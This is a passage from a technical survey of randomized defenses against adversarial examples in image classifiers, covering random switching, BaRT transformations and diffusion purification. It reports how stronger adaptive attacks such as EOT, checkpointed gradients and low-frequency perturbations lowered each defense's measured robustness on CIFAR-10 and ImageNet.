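PNI had passed the usual checks for gradient masking, such as whether a multi-step attack beats a single-step one. It still passes that check on the first noisy network in the table, where accuracy is 71.24% under single-step FGSM and 60.60% under multi-step PGD. The noise weakens PGD, but not enough for the checks to detect, because they only catch attacks that fail badly. Popovic and colleagues recommend always including EOT, though they warn that even this may not catch every case.

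### Switching between blocks

Noise and pruning both produce variations on one underlying network, which an attacker can study by switching off the randomness. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid relying on a single underlying network. They split a network into blocks and trained several versions of each block, called channels, with the same structure but different weights. For each prediction, a switch randomly picks one channel per block. Two blocks with 30 channels each give 900 possible networks.

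The developer trains the network one block at a time, from the bottom up. After training the first block's channels, the developer freezes them and trains the second block while the first switches between its channels, so that the second block's channels learn to work with any of the first's. A prediction takes about as much computation as before, but the device has to store roughly 30 times as many weights. The method uses no adversarial training, so any robustness has to come from the switching.

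On CIFAR-10, the switching network was 78.69% accurate, against 79.17% for the original. At a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded on 51.1% of images, and a variant with a different loss function on 54.5%. The same attacks succeeded every time against SAP, dropout and Gaussian noise. Averaging over 10 samples with EOT raised the success rates only marginally, and Wang and colleagues saw no significant gain from more samples. Attacking a single fixed network out of the 900 worked less well than ordinary PGD, as expected if the networks have different weaknesses.

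This looks much better than SAP, but there are several reasons not to read it as 49% robust accuracy:

- The attacks were targeted, meaning that they had to produce one specific wrong label. A picture that ended up with some other wrong label counted as a success for the defense.
- The listed step size is 0.1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each step is more than three times the whole budget. If it runs from 0 to 255, then 100 steps can move a value by at most 10 levels, which leaves little room for steps that cancel out.
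- Wang and colleagues found that the defenses with the most variable gradients resisted PGD best. They took this as support for their design, but gradient masking would produce the same pattern.

They also caution that a defense can seem insensitive to EOT without being resistant to it. A better test is feasible because 900 networks are few enough to average exactly. A hundred steps would take 90,000 backward passes, or 15 minutes per picture at 100 passes a second, which should be achievable with a network this small. Until someone runs an untargeted attack of that kind, the robustness of random switching remains open.

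### Smoothing the features

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2021) also uses noise, adding it near the end of the network, after the network has reduced the image to 512 features. The network outputs a mean and a spread for each feature. The defense uses these to draw 100 random feature lists, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. Only the last layer runs 100 times, so the extra computation is about 2%.

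The training is adversarial, with added terms that keep the features of a picture close to those of its altered version and make the predictions with and without noise agree. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the strongest of six attacks for each picture, the results were:

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone (best baseline) | 80.58% | 49.80% |
| Feature smoothing, noise switched off | 80.51% | 50.64% |
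| Feature smoothing, vote over 100 draws | 77.68% | 51.00% |

Nearly all of the 51% robust accuracy comes from the training. The method gains 1.2 points over the baseline, and 0.84 of them remain when the noise is off. The random draws contribute the other 0.36 points but lower accuracy on unaltered pictures by almost 3 points. Switching the noise off raised robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points in three variants that Addepalli and colleagues trained with parts of the method removed.

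EOT made almost no difference here: accuracy was 54.00% under ordinary PGD and 54.60% under EOT with 100 samples. (Both are higher than 51% because this test used a single attack.) Addepalli and colleagues conclude that the ordinary gradients were already reliable. That is plausible, since they trained the network to give the same answer with and without noise, but randomness that barely affects the gradients doesn't add much protection.

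### Oscillating neurons

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes oscillatory predictive learning, which uses no adversarial training. Each neuron in the best model holds an angle instead of a single strength. Over several rounds, the picture and neighboring neurons change each neuron's angle, and neighbors tend to pull each other into alignment. The only randomness is in the starting angles. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another.

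On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, with 20 EOT samples per step. Habibi and colleagues list 75.28% for a leading adversarially trained model that took more than 200 times as much computation to train. They stress that the attack protocols differ.

Habibi and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, computing adversarial examples on an ordinary network and testing them on their own. The attack used none of their model's weights, yet it lowered accuracy to 70.59%, so robust accuracy can be no higher than that. They say that the AutoAttack score should not be read as a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further.

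When an attack without the weights beats one with them, it is a classic sign of gradient masking. Other tests gave evidence against masking. A query-only attack left accuracy at 81.81%, and PGD kept improving slowly with more steps. The random starting angles are probably not the explanation, because a version with fixed angles scored 76.81%, although some of its other settings also differed. If the gradients are misleading for another reason, such as the repeated turning, EOT won't help, since it only averages out randomness. Robustness also depends heavily on the number of dimensions in each neuron's direction. Using four instead of two raised ordinary accuracy to 92.06% but cut accuracy under attack to 0.03%.

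### Attackers who can only send queries

Many recent defenses that randomize features or outputs have large reported gains, but these are against attackers who don't have the weights. Such attackers rely on small differences between outputs, which noise easily hides. For example, if a small change to the input shifts a score by 0.001 and the defense adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every answer, the attacker needs about 800 pairs of queries to reduce the error to the size of the signal. An attacker with the weights avoids this problem by computing the gradient directly instead of subtracting two noisy scores.

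Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, provide the clearest case. Their defense multiplies all of a model's logits (the raw class scores) by one random positive number $m$. On a CIFAR-10 network, this cut the success rate of Square, a strong query attack, from 100% to 43% when $m$ ranged from 0.5 to 1,000. But multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes which is highest:

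$$\arg\max_k\, m z_k = \arg\max_k\, z_k.$$

The defended model therefore gives exactly the same labels as the undefended one. A weight holder can run PGD on a copy without the scaling, and every adversarial example will work on the defended model, so robust accuracy against that attacker doesn't change. Dashtbani and colleagues assume a model that runs as an online service, and say that the defense doesn't work against attackers who use only the predicted label.

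The argument is less exact for random features, because noise inside the network can change the label. Dashtbani and colleagues tested an existing defense of this type, which lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.64 points. Averaging 10 queries at a time raised the Square attack's success rate against it from 58.90% to 71.59%. A weight holder could attack the network with the noise switched off and push each picture well past the boundary between two labels. The noise rarely changes the label of an ordinary picture, so it would probably not change these pictures back to their original labels.

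*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) avoids randomness because attackers can average it away. Its defense alters the reported scores by a fixed calculation that points query attackers in the wrong direction. It also leaves the predicted label unchanged, so an attacker who holds the weights can ignore it just as easily.

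## The Barrage of Random Transforms and how much randomness is enough

Random resizing probably failed because its patterns were too similar, so a natural response is to make the randomness far more varied. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) did this in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* with a defense called BaRT, which has 25 kinds of image transformation, including blurs, added noise, color changes and coarser color levels. For each prediction, BaRT picks up to 10 of them, applies them in random order, and draws the strength of each at random. There are about 12 trillion ways to choose and order 10 of the 25 transformations, before counting the strengths.

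Each transformation is a weak defense, and the team could beat any of them used alone. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an article by the same team, explains that attackers had already broken combinations of up to three defenses. The team hoped that no single change to a picture could survive ten transformations.

On ImageNet, BaRT with 10 transformations was 65% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 76% for the same kind of network without it. Under attack, BaRT's accuracy fell to 36% and the unprotected network's to 0%. The claimed 24-fold improvement compares BaRT with an adversarially trained network that was 1.5% accurate under attack, and the factor is so large mainly because that baseline is very weak.

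The team also argued that, as in cryptography, a defense can be good enough if breaking it takes more computing than anyone would be willing to do. Running all their attacks took almost a year of computing on a DGX, a server with several graphics processors.

### A poor substitute for the gradient

Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient. For most transformations they trained a small network to imitate the transformation and used that network's gradient.

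Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, checked whether the imitations were any good. They rebuilt BaRT, since its code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack was PGD with EOT, with 40 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Only the source of the gradient varied:

| Gradient used by the attacker | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 with exact gradients |
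|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity (ignore the transformations) | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.24% | 26.06% |

An attacker who ignored the transformations on the backward pass did better than one who used the imitation networks. These networks could not reproduce some transformations, such as random cropping, because each output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 11 places away. Cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel picture moves its contents much further than that. The networks had also been trained on unaltered pictures, but during the attack they received pictures that other transformations had already changed.

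Such errors compound. The gradient through ten transformations is a product with one factor for each,

$$\nabla_x L = J_{1}^{\top} J_{2}^{\top} \cdots J_{10}^{\top}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the $i$-th transformation and $z$ is the fully transformed picture. One bad factor can ruin the whole product.

### From 70% to 6%

BaRT might have failed only because its transformations were badly chosen, so Sitawarin and colleagues built a stronger version. They started from 33 transformations and replaced steps that had no usable gradient with smooth ones. An automated search tuned the settings by training and attacking a new network at every trial. The final Imagenette defense applied up to 14 transformations from a pool of 18 and averaged the class probabilities over 20 random runs. It was 89.04% accurate on unaltered pictures.

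Standard EOT left this defense at 70.79%. The researchers' own attack left it at 6.34%. They changed four things, all of which make the gradient less noisy:

- **The loss.** Standard EOT computes a loss for each random draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the logits first, giving $F$, and then maximizes $\max_{j\neq y} F_j - F_y$, the lead of the best wrong class over the right one.
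- **The order.** Within each step, all samples use the same transformations in the same order, and only their strengths vary. This biases the gradient, yet it reduced accuracy under standard EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%.
- **The path through the network.** The networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to a signal passing straight through. The attack halves the gradient through the corrections, which leaves a gradient that agrees better between draws.
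- **Momentum.** The attack keeps six running totals of past gradients, each with a different memory length, and moves along their average.

The change of loss probably helps because, under the usual cross-entropy loss, a draw that the network classifies correctly with high confidence has almost no gradient, while a draw that it already misclassifies has a large one. Much of the averaged gradient in standard EOT therefore comes from draws on which the attack already succeeds.

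No single change was enough. Accuracy was 51% with the new loss and the halved gradients but no momentum, and 23% with the new momentum but the old loss.

Sitawarin and colleagues then added adversarial training, using 50 steps of their attack to make the training examples:

| Network | Imagenette, unaltered | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
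| Adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES (a variant of it) | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Transformations and adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

On Imagenette, adding adversarial training to the random transformations improved almost nothing. The attack needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy levels off, so the 50 steps used in training produced weak examples to learn from. Adversarial training helped more on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, an ordinary network has 0% accuracy under attack. The transformations alone raised this to 29.91%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 41.30%. Adversarial training without any randomness was still 4 to 6 points more accurate than the combination.

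### Why 12 trillion choices don't make an attack expensive

As with random resizing, an attacker can sample the sequences instead of trying them all. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for gradient methods with noisy gradients. After $T$ steps, the remaining error is of order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the gradients. The number of possible draws doesn't appear. The result assumes a smooth, convex problem, which attacking a neural network is not, but their experiments fit it: the attacks with the least noisy gradients were the strongest.

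Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that many randomized defenses don't even have enough spread to require EOT. They reran published attacks on five defenses with a single sample per step, changing only the number of steps and the step size. The table counts gradient computations per picture:

| Defense | Gradients with averaging | Gradients without | Success without |
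|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detecting attacks by adding noise | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The attacks that used averaging succeeded every time. One of the defenses they broke, which keeps only the largest activations, isn't random, but attackers added noise and averaged over it to get a usable gradient. Against random resizing, an attacker can succeed by computing 200 gradients, which cover fewer than 2% of the defense's possible patterns.

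Plain PGD works because its steps average out the randomness. If each step is small, the picture hardly changes between steps, so successive gradients act like repeated samples at nearly the same point. Moves caused by one unusual draw mostly cancel, while moves common to many draws add up. Because this depends on small steps, Gao and colleagues had to reduce the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 for random crops.

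EOT helps when there is more randomness. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet networks that added heavy Gaussian noise to each picture, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each attack used 1,000 gradients per picture. Attacks that averaged 10 gradients at each of 100 steps succeeded on 40.3% of pictures, compared with 34.8% for attacks that took 1,000 steps with one gradient each.

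Attacking BaRT's successor also took a modest amount of computation. A thousand steps with 10 samples each take 10,000 backward passes, or under two minutes at 100 passes a second, though slow transformations would add time. The year of computing that the BaRT team reported covered their whole set of experiments. An attacker does the computation once for each picture and can reuse the result, whereas the defender needs 20 runs for every prediction.

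### Robustness that comes from mistakes

A defender could respond by increasing the spread. Gao and colleagues argue that this runs into a trade-off with invariance. A classifier $F$ is invariant to a random transformation $t_\theta$ if its answer never depends on the draw:

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } x.$$

A defender wants the classifier to be invariant to the transformations, because otherwise they cause errors on ordinary pictures. But if the classifier is fully invariant, an attacker can ignore the transformations and attack $F$ directly.

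They prove the trade-off in a small example. Each input is a number $x$. Inputs of class $+1$ are centered on $+1$ and those of class $-1$ on $-1$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier returns the sign of $x$, and the attacker may move $x$ by up to 1. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 before classifying.

The added number moves the classes to 2 and 0, so a threshold of 0 is now in the wrong place. Retraining moves the threshold to 1, halfway between them. If the defender also takes a majority vote over many draws, the noise cancels and the classifier becomes the original one again. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of initially correct inputs that stay correct under attack. The third column follows from the same formulas:

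| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct before and after the attack | Share of correct inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 50% | 70.4% |
| Threshold retrained | 76.0% | 50% | 65.8% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |

The theorem covers every threshold $k$ between 0 and 1. As $k$ rises, the classifier agrees with the original more often and becomes more accurate, but the surviving share strictly falls. This is because the share's derivative has the same sign as $e^k - e$, which is negative for $k$ below 1. Voting then removes any remaining protection.

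The third column shows that half of all inputs are classified correctly under attack in every row. The defense raises the share of initially correct inputs that stay correct under attack from 59.4% to 70.4% only because it misclassifies more inputs before the attack. It therefore doesn't improve robust accuracy as usually defined, which counts all inputs.

The exact tie depends on the budget being 1. At a budget of 0.5, adding the random number would lower robust accuracy from 69.1% to 60.9%. At a budget of 2, it would raise robust accuracy from 15.9% to 28.9%, but a majority vote would undo that gain too.

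Real networks showed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the inputs of a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. A targeted attack succeeded on 0.0% of pictures, but the network's accuracy was 12.3%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Training on noisy pictures raised accuracy to 71.1% and the attack's success rate to 18.1%. With up to six BaRT transformations on Imagenette, training brought accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate close to 100%.

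The noise-trained network still resisted most targeted attacks, so training doesn't always remove all the protection. The proof covers only one simple classifier, and the BaRT experiments used a small part of the full defense. But the results explain why a defense can look strongest when the network behind it is nearly useless.

### When the random choices disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest a better use of randomness: send inputs to separate components that don't share weaknesses. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, try something close to this. They put four small trainable filters in front of a fixed network and pick one at random for each prediction. Training keeps the network accurate through every filter while pushing the filters' gradients apart. For filters $i$ and $j$ with gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, the quantity to reduce is

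$$\Gamma_{ij} = \left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)^2.$$

This value is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. At 0, a small step along $g_i$ has almost no effect through filter $j$. The paper's theorem therefore bounds how well a change computed on one filter works on the others.

However, an attacker with the weights can use all the filters. If four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a step along their sum raises the loss through every filter by half as much as a step of the same length along that filter's own gradient. Perpendicular gradients therefore make the attack harder but not impossible. They also make the average gradient harder to estimate from a small sample, so a weak EOT attack will make the defense look stronger than it is.

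Guesmi and Shafique's main adaptive tests used five EOT samples per step. They also varied the number on a vision transformer that was 80.48% accurate on unaltered pictures:

| ℓ∞ budget | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 4/255, increasing the samples from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 19 points, and accuracy was still falling. The 38.57% is therefore an upper bound that is probably too high. With only four filters, the attacker can compute all four gradients and get the exact average instead of sampling. This takes four backward passes per step, one fewer than the main test used.

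The choice of gradient mattered here, as it did for BaRT. In the main tests, the same transformer had 64.17% accuracy under PGD when the attack used the identity in place of the filters' gradients, and 56.74% when it used the real gradients.

### Testing a randomized defense

These cases suggest that an evaluator should first freeze the randomness and run ordinary PGD, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If PGD fails on a network without adversarial training, the gradient is probably faulty and more samples won't fix it. This check might have exposed BaRT's imitation networks.

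Gao and colleagues advise trying plain PGD before EOT once the randomness is back on, to find out how weak an attack can be and still succeed. The evaluator then raises the number of samples and steps until accuracy stops falling. The step size needs retuning each time, because Gao and colleagues found that plain PGD works best with small steps and EOT with larger ones.

A plateau is necessary but doesn't prove that the attack is strong. Against Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defense, standard EOT with 200 steps left accuracy at 74.81%, 74.46% and 76.06% with 5, 10 and 20 samples. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported about 75% for a defense whose robust accuracy is at most 6.34%. AutoAttack's mode for randomized models was even weaker, leaving accuracy at 88.62%, almost the same as on unaltered pictures. AutoAttack usually stops working on a picture after one error, which may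 be due to a chance draw of the transforms. Evaluators therefore have to vary the loss and the optimizer as well as the number of samples.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a defense which averages over many random draws should get enough of them before an attack counts as successful. Evaluators typically used 10 to 30 draws, so few that an error may be due to chance. Evaluators should also compare the result with that of the same network trained the same way without randomness, the comparison that exposed the problem with noise injection.

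A defense that passes these tests still needs to be tested against an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, by working out what each one depended on. One defense added noise to a picture and flagged it if its classification was suspiciously stable. The attack altered the picture so that its logits, and the way they responded to noise, resembled those of a real picture from another class. It succeeded every time.

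Another of the thirteen was ME-Net, which masks random pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, a method that assumes a picture's rows and columns follow a few common patterns. The network trains on pictures rebuilt from many different masks, so it learns to give the same answer whichever pixels are missing. ME-Net closely resembles the earlier pixel-dropping defense, and an attacker can likewise average over masks and approximate the gradient of the filling step. Tramèr and colleagues found ME-Net ineffective too. They concluded more generally that adding randomness rarely helps a defense that has no principled reason for using it.

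## Diffusion purification and its falling robustness scores

Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture to drown out the attacker's change. A diffusion model, a generative network that makes pictures by removing noise step by step, then cleans the picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, which works with an existing classifier and at first seemed to beat adversarial training. Within two years, better attacks had lowered its measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to about 46%.

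### How DiffPure cleans a picture

DiffPure first fades the picture slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

$$x_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $x_a$ is the attacked picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_T$ sets how much of the picture remains. With the usual CIFAR-10 settings, $\bar\alpha_T$ is about 0.90, so the picture keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, compared with the attacker's limit of 8.

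DiffPure then removes the noise in about 100 small steps. At each step, a network computes an estimate $\hat\epsilon_t$ of the noise in the current picture $x_t$. The defense subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad b_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are fixed in advance for each step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$.

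Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the content the classifier needs. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of ordinary ones. This doesn't prove that the attack disappears, and neither does their upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original, which is never smaller than the attacker's change.

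The noise hides each pixel's change much better than it hides the whole pattern. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8 levels moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 443 levels, or about 420 after the fading. The noise moves the picture only about 41 levels in that direction, so the pattern is still roughly ten times as large as the noise there. The denoising network has to remove the pattern, and it can make mistakes too.

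Diffusion purification removes adversarial patterns that were computed without taking the purifier into account. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then purified the resulting images. Accuracy was 89.58%, about the same as on unaltered images. An attacker who holds the weights would instead compute the gradient through the purifier and the classifier together.

### Why the gradient was hard to get

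*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three obstacles to computing gradients through diffusion purification. First, a hundred or more runs of a deep network form a chain of thousands of layers, along which gradients can vanish or explode. Second, ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every layer, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Third, the random noise makes each gradient unreliable.

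Nie and colleagues dealt with the memory problem by using the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them. It solves a second equation from the output back to the input and computes the gradient along the way. They combined this method with AutoAttack and 20 EOT samples, and tested 512 images. The larger of their two classifiers reached 71.29% accuracy under this attack, 4.69 points above the best adversarially trained network of that size that used no extra training data.

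The result passed some of the usual checks. A query-only attack did worse than the gradient attack, and accuracy stopped falling after 5 EOT samples. But as with the random transformations, a plateau can also mean the attack has a problem that more samples won't fix.

### From 71% to 46%

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, traced the problem to the adjoint method, which is exact in theory but in practice depends on how accurately a numerical solver solves the equation. They instead used a surrogate chain that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, making it short enough for ordinary backpropagation. The attacker computes gradients on the short chain, then uses the resulting picture to attack the full chain.

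With PGD and EOT, accuracy was 74.38% under the adjoint gradients and 46.84% under the surrogate gradients. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) compare the original 71.29% with 51.13%, which they cite as Lee and Kim's result. Lee and Kim also found that PGD was much stronger than AutoAttack, which left accuracy at 63.60% even with the surrogate gradients. AutoAttack adjusts its step size as it runs, and Li and colleagues suggest that randomness disrupts this adjustment.

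Kang and colleagues used checkpointing to remove the need for a shorter chain. The attacker runs the full chain once and stores only the picture after each step. For CIFAR-10, a hundred pictures take little more than a megabyte. Going backward, the attacker reruns one step at a time from its stored picture, computes the gradient through it, and frees the memory. This gives the full gradient with almost constant memory, but the attacker has to run each step twice.

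DiffAttack also adds a second loss to the classification loss. If $x_t$ is the picture at some noise level on the way in and $x'_t$ the picture at the same level on the way out, the attacker maximizes

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[a(t)\,d(x_t, x'_t)\big],$$

where $d$ is a distance, $a(t)$ weights the noise levels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second term pushes the denoising off course at many points along the chain, so the attacker doesn't depend only on a gradient from the far end. The attack also keeps working on a picture after one wrong label, because that error may be due to chance. It left DiffPure at 45.31%.

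Li and colleagues got almost the same result with no extra loss. They ran ordinary PGD with checkpointing for 200 steps and averaged 20 samples at each step, which left 45.83%. An earlier full-gradient attack, with too few steps or samples in their view, had left 53.52%. Doubling the samples gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both within the variation between runs. These are the results in order:

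| Attack on DiffPure | What changed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 2022 | Adjoint gradients | 71.29% |
| PGD with EOT, 2023 | Gradients from a shorter chain | 51.13% |
| DiffAttack, 2023 | Checkpointing and a second loss | 45.31% |
| PGD with EOT, 2024 | Checkpointing, 200 steps, 20 samples | 45.83% |

The last two figures are effectively equal, since sampling error on 512 pictures is about two points.

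Li and colleagues also tested a version of the purifier that adds noise at the start but none during denoising. Its accuracy under attack was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. The long chain of steps had made the gradient hard to compute but gave no lasting protection.

The fresh noise during denoising therefore raised robustness by less than 5 points, from 41.21% to 45.83%. In a similar comparison by Nie and colleagues, which used the adjoint method, it had seemed to add 31 points, raising robustness from 39.86% to 70.64%. Their attack probably worked reasonably well on the version without fresh noise and failed on the version with it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) likewise concludes that these defenses rely more on randomness to evade effective attacks than on removing the attacker's change.

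### Faulty gradients and repeated tries

Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found several errors in earlier attack code. For example, a common solver library rounds the time points, so a backward pass that ignores the rounding runs the network at slightly different times from the forward pass. With corrected gradients, an attack of only 10 steps left DiffPure with a robustness score of 48.05%.

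The errors mattered most for purifiers that use the input as a guide. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and steers the denoising toward the input picture, so the whole gradient has to pass through the steering. Standard software leaves out the second derivatives needed for this. MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%, but it fell to 25.78% with the missing gradients restored, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

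Most of these tests purified the final picture once. Wang, Fu and colleagues argued in *DiffHammer* (2024) that this understates the risk when an attacker can submit the same picture again. Suppose each purification of an attacked picture has a 15% chance of giving a wrong label. Ten tries then produce at least one error about 80% of the time, since $1-0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$. If the defender purifies ten copies and takes a majority vote, the result is wrong only about once in 700 votes.

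Kassis and colleagues scored two purifiers in two ways on 256 CIFAR-10 images, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. DiffPure kept 17.19% accuracy when an attack counted as successful if any of 10 purified copies was misclassified, and 39.45% when the copies' vote had to be wrong. GDMP, a purifier that also uses the input as a guide, kept 7.03% and 16.8%, respectively.

The 17.19% is not comparable with the earlier 45.83%. The attack checked 10 copies after each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first success, so it had as many as 1,000 chances to find one error. The result is a fair measure if the attacker can retry freely, as a spammer or a phone's owner often can, but it is much less informative about an attacker with one try.

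Voting therefore helps against repeated attempts, but it didn't raise DiffPure's scores above those from the earlier single-purification tests. Kassis and colleagues report that voting over more purified copies is more robust, though each added copy requires another purification.

Researchers disagree about how to attack the randomness. DiffHammer targets the purifications that are easiest to fool, on the theory that gradients from the others mislead the attacker. Kassis and colleagues argue that an accurate average gradient is enough because it steers the purifier itself toward wrong outputs. Their tests mostly support this. When both attacks used the corrected gradients, DiffHammer's method beat plain averaging by only 3 pictures out of 256 on DiffPure under voting, and did worse on GDMP, where it left robustness at 25.39%, compared with 16.8% for averaging. DiffAttack's second loss gave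 no advantage on DiffPure.

### Smooth changes and shared weaknesses

To beat the vote, Kassis and colleagues changed the kind of perturbation. Ordinary attacks alter neighboring pixels in unrelated ways, so the changes look like noise and are easy to remove. Their low-frequency attack passes the picture through a series of small blurring filters, with separate learned weights at every pixel, so that its changes spread smoothly over neighboring pixels. It limits the change in LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a person, instead of using an ℓ∞ budget.

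This attack cut DiffPure's robustness score on CIFAR-10 to between 2.73% and 3.13%, depending on the classifier, even with a vote over 128 copies. On ImageNet, with votes over 8 copies, the score fell to 0%. The attacker could change individual pixels by more than 8 levels, so these figures don't replace the 45.83%. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure scored only 0.78%, so the results also don't show that adversarial training is better.

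*TARO* (2026) repeated the low-frequency attack on a newer variant of DiffPure and on a one-step denoiser. Both fell to 0.0%, while TARO's own purifier remained substantially more robust and also withstood attack images computed on the DiffPure variant. These results are only weak evidence of how TARO would perform against an adaptive attack, given how DiffPure's first score fell, because the developers ran the tests themselves and used an attack designed for older purifiers.

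Having many purifiers to choose from may not help much. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran PGD with EOT on a single diffusion purifier, without seeing or querying the others. They then tested the resulting images on eight other defenses, including blurring, JPEG compression and several diffusion purifiers. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual size.

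All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which the attacker had, so the figure doesn't apply to an attacker who also lacks the classifier. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier doesn't fully explain why attacks transfer between purifiers, because attacks computed on weak purifiers transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion-based ones. If so, a defender gains little by picking a purifier at random for each picture, because one change to the picture usually fools most of them.

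### Compared with adversarial training

Li and colleagues compared purification with adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. They used PGD with EOT on the purifiers and AutoAttack on the other networks because each was the stronger attack on that type of defense. The adversarially trained network in the table did best of four at the ℓ∞ budget. ADBM is their own purifier, a diffusion model trained further to turn noisy attacked pictures back into the originals. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all changes in brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

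| Defense | Unaltered pictures | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure, 5 denoising steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM, 5 denoising steps | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

At the ℓ∞ budget, adversarial training is ahead by 23 points or more. The adversarially trained network in this comparison dates from 2023, and the gap has probably widened since, because the leading adversarially trained model that Habibi and colleagues list reaches 75.28%. The original claim that DiffPure beats adversarial training no longer holds for this attack.

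Purification does much better under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets. The adversarially trained networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, and their robustness transferred poorly to the other two budgets. A diffusion model without adversarial training isn't specialized to one kind of perturbation, which is the best remaining argument for using it. A developer who knows in advance which budget matters can train for it instead.

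### The cost of each picture

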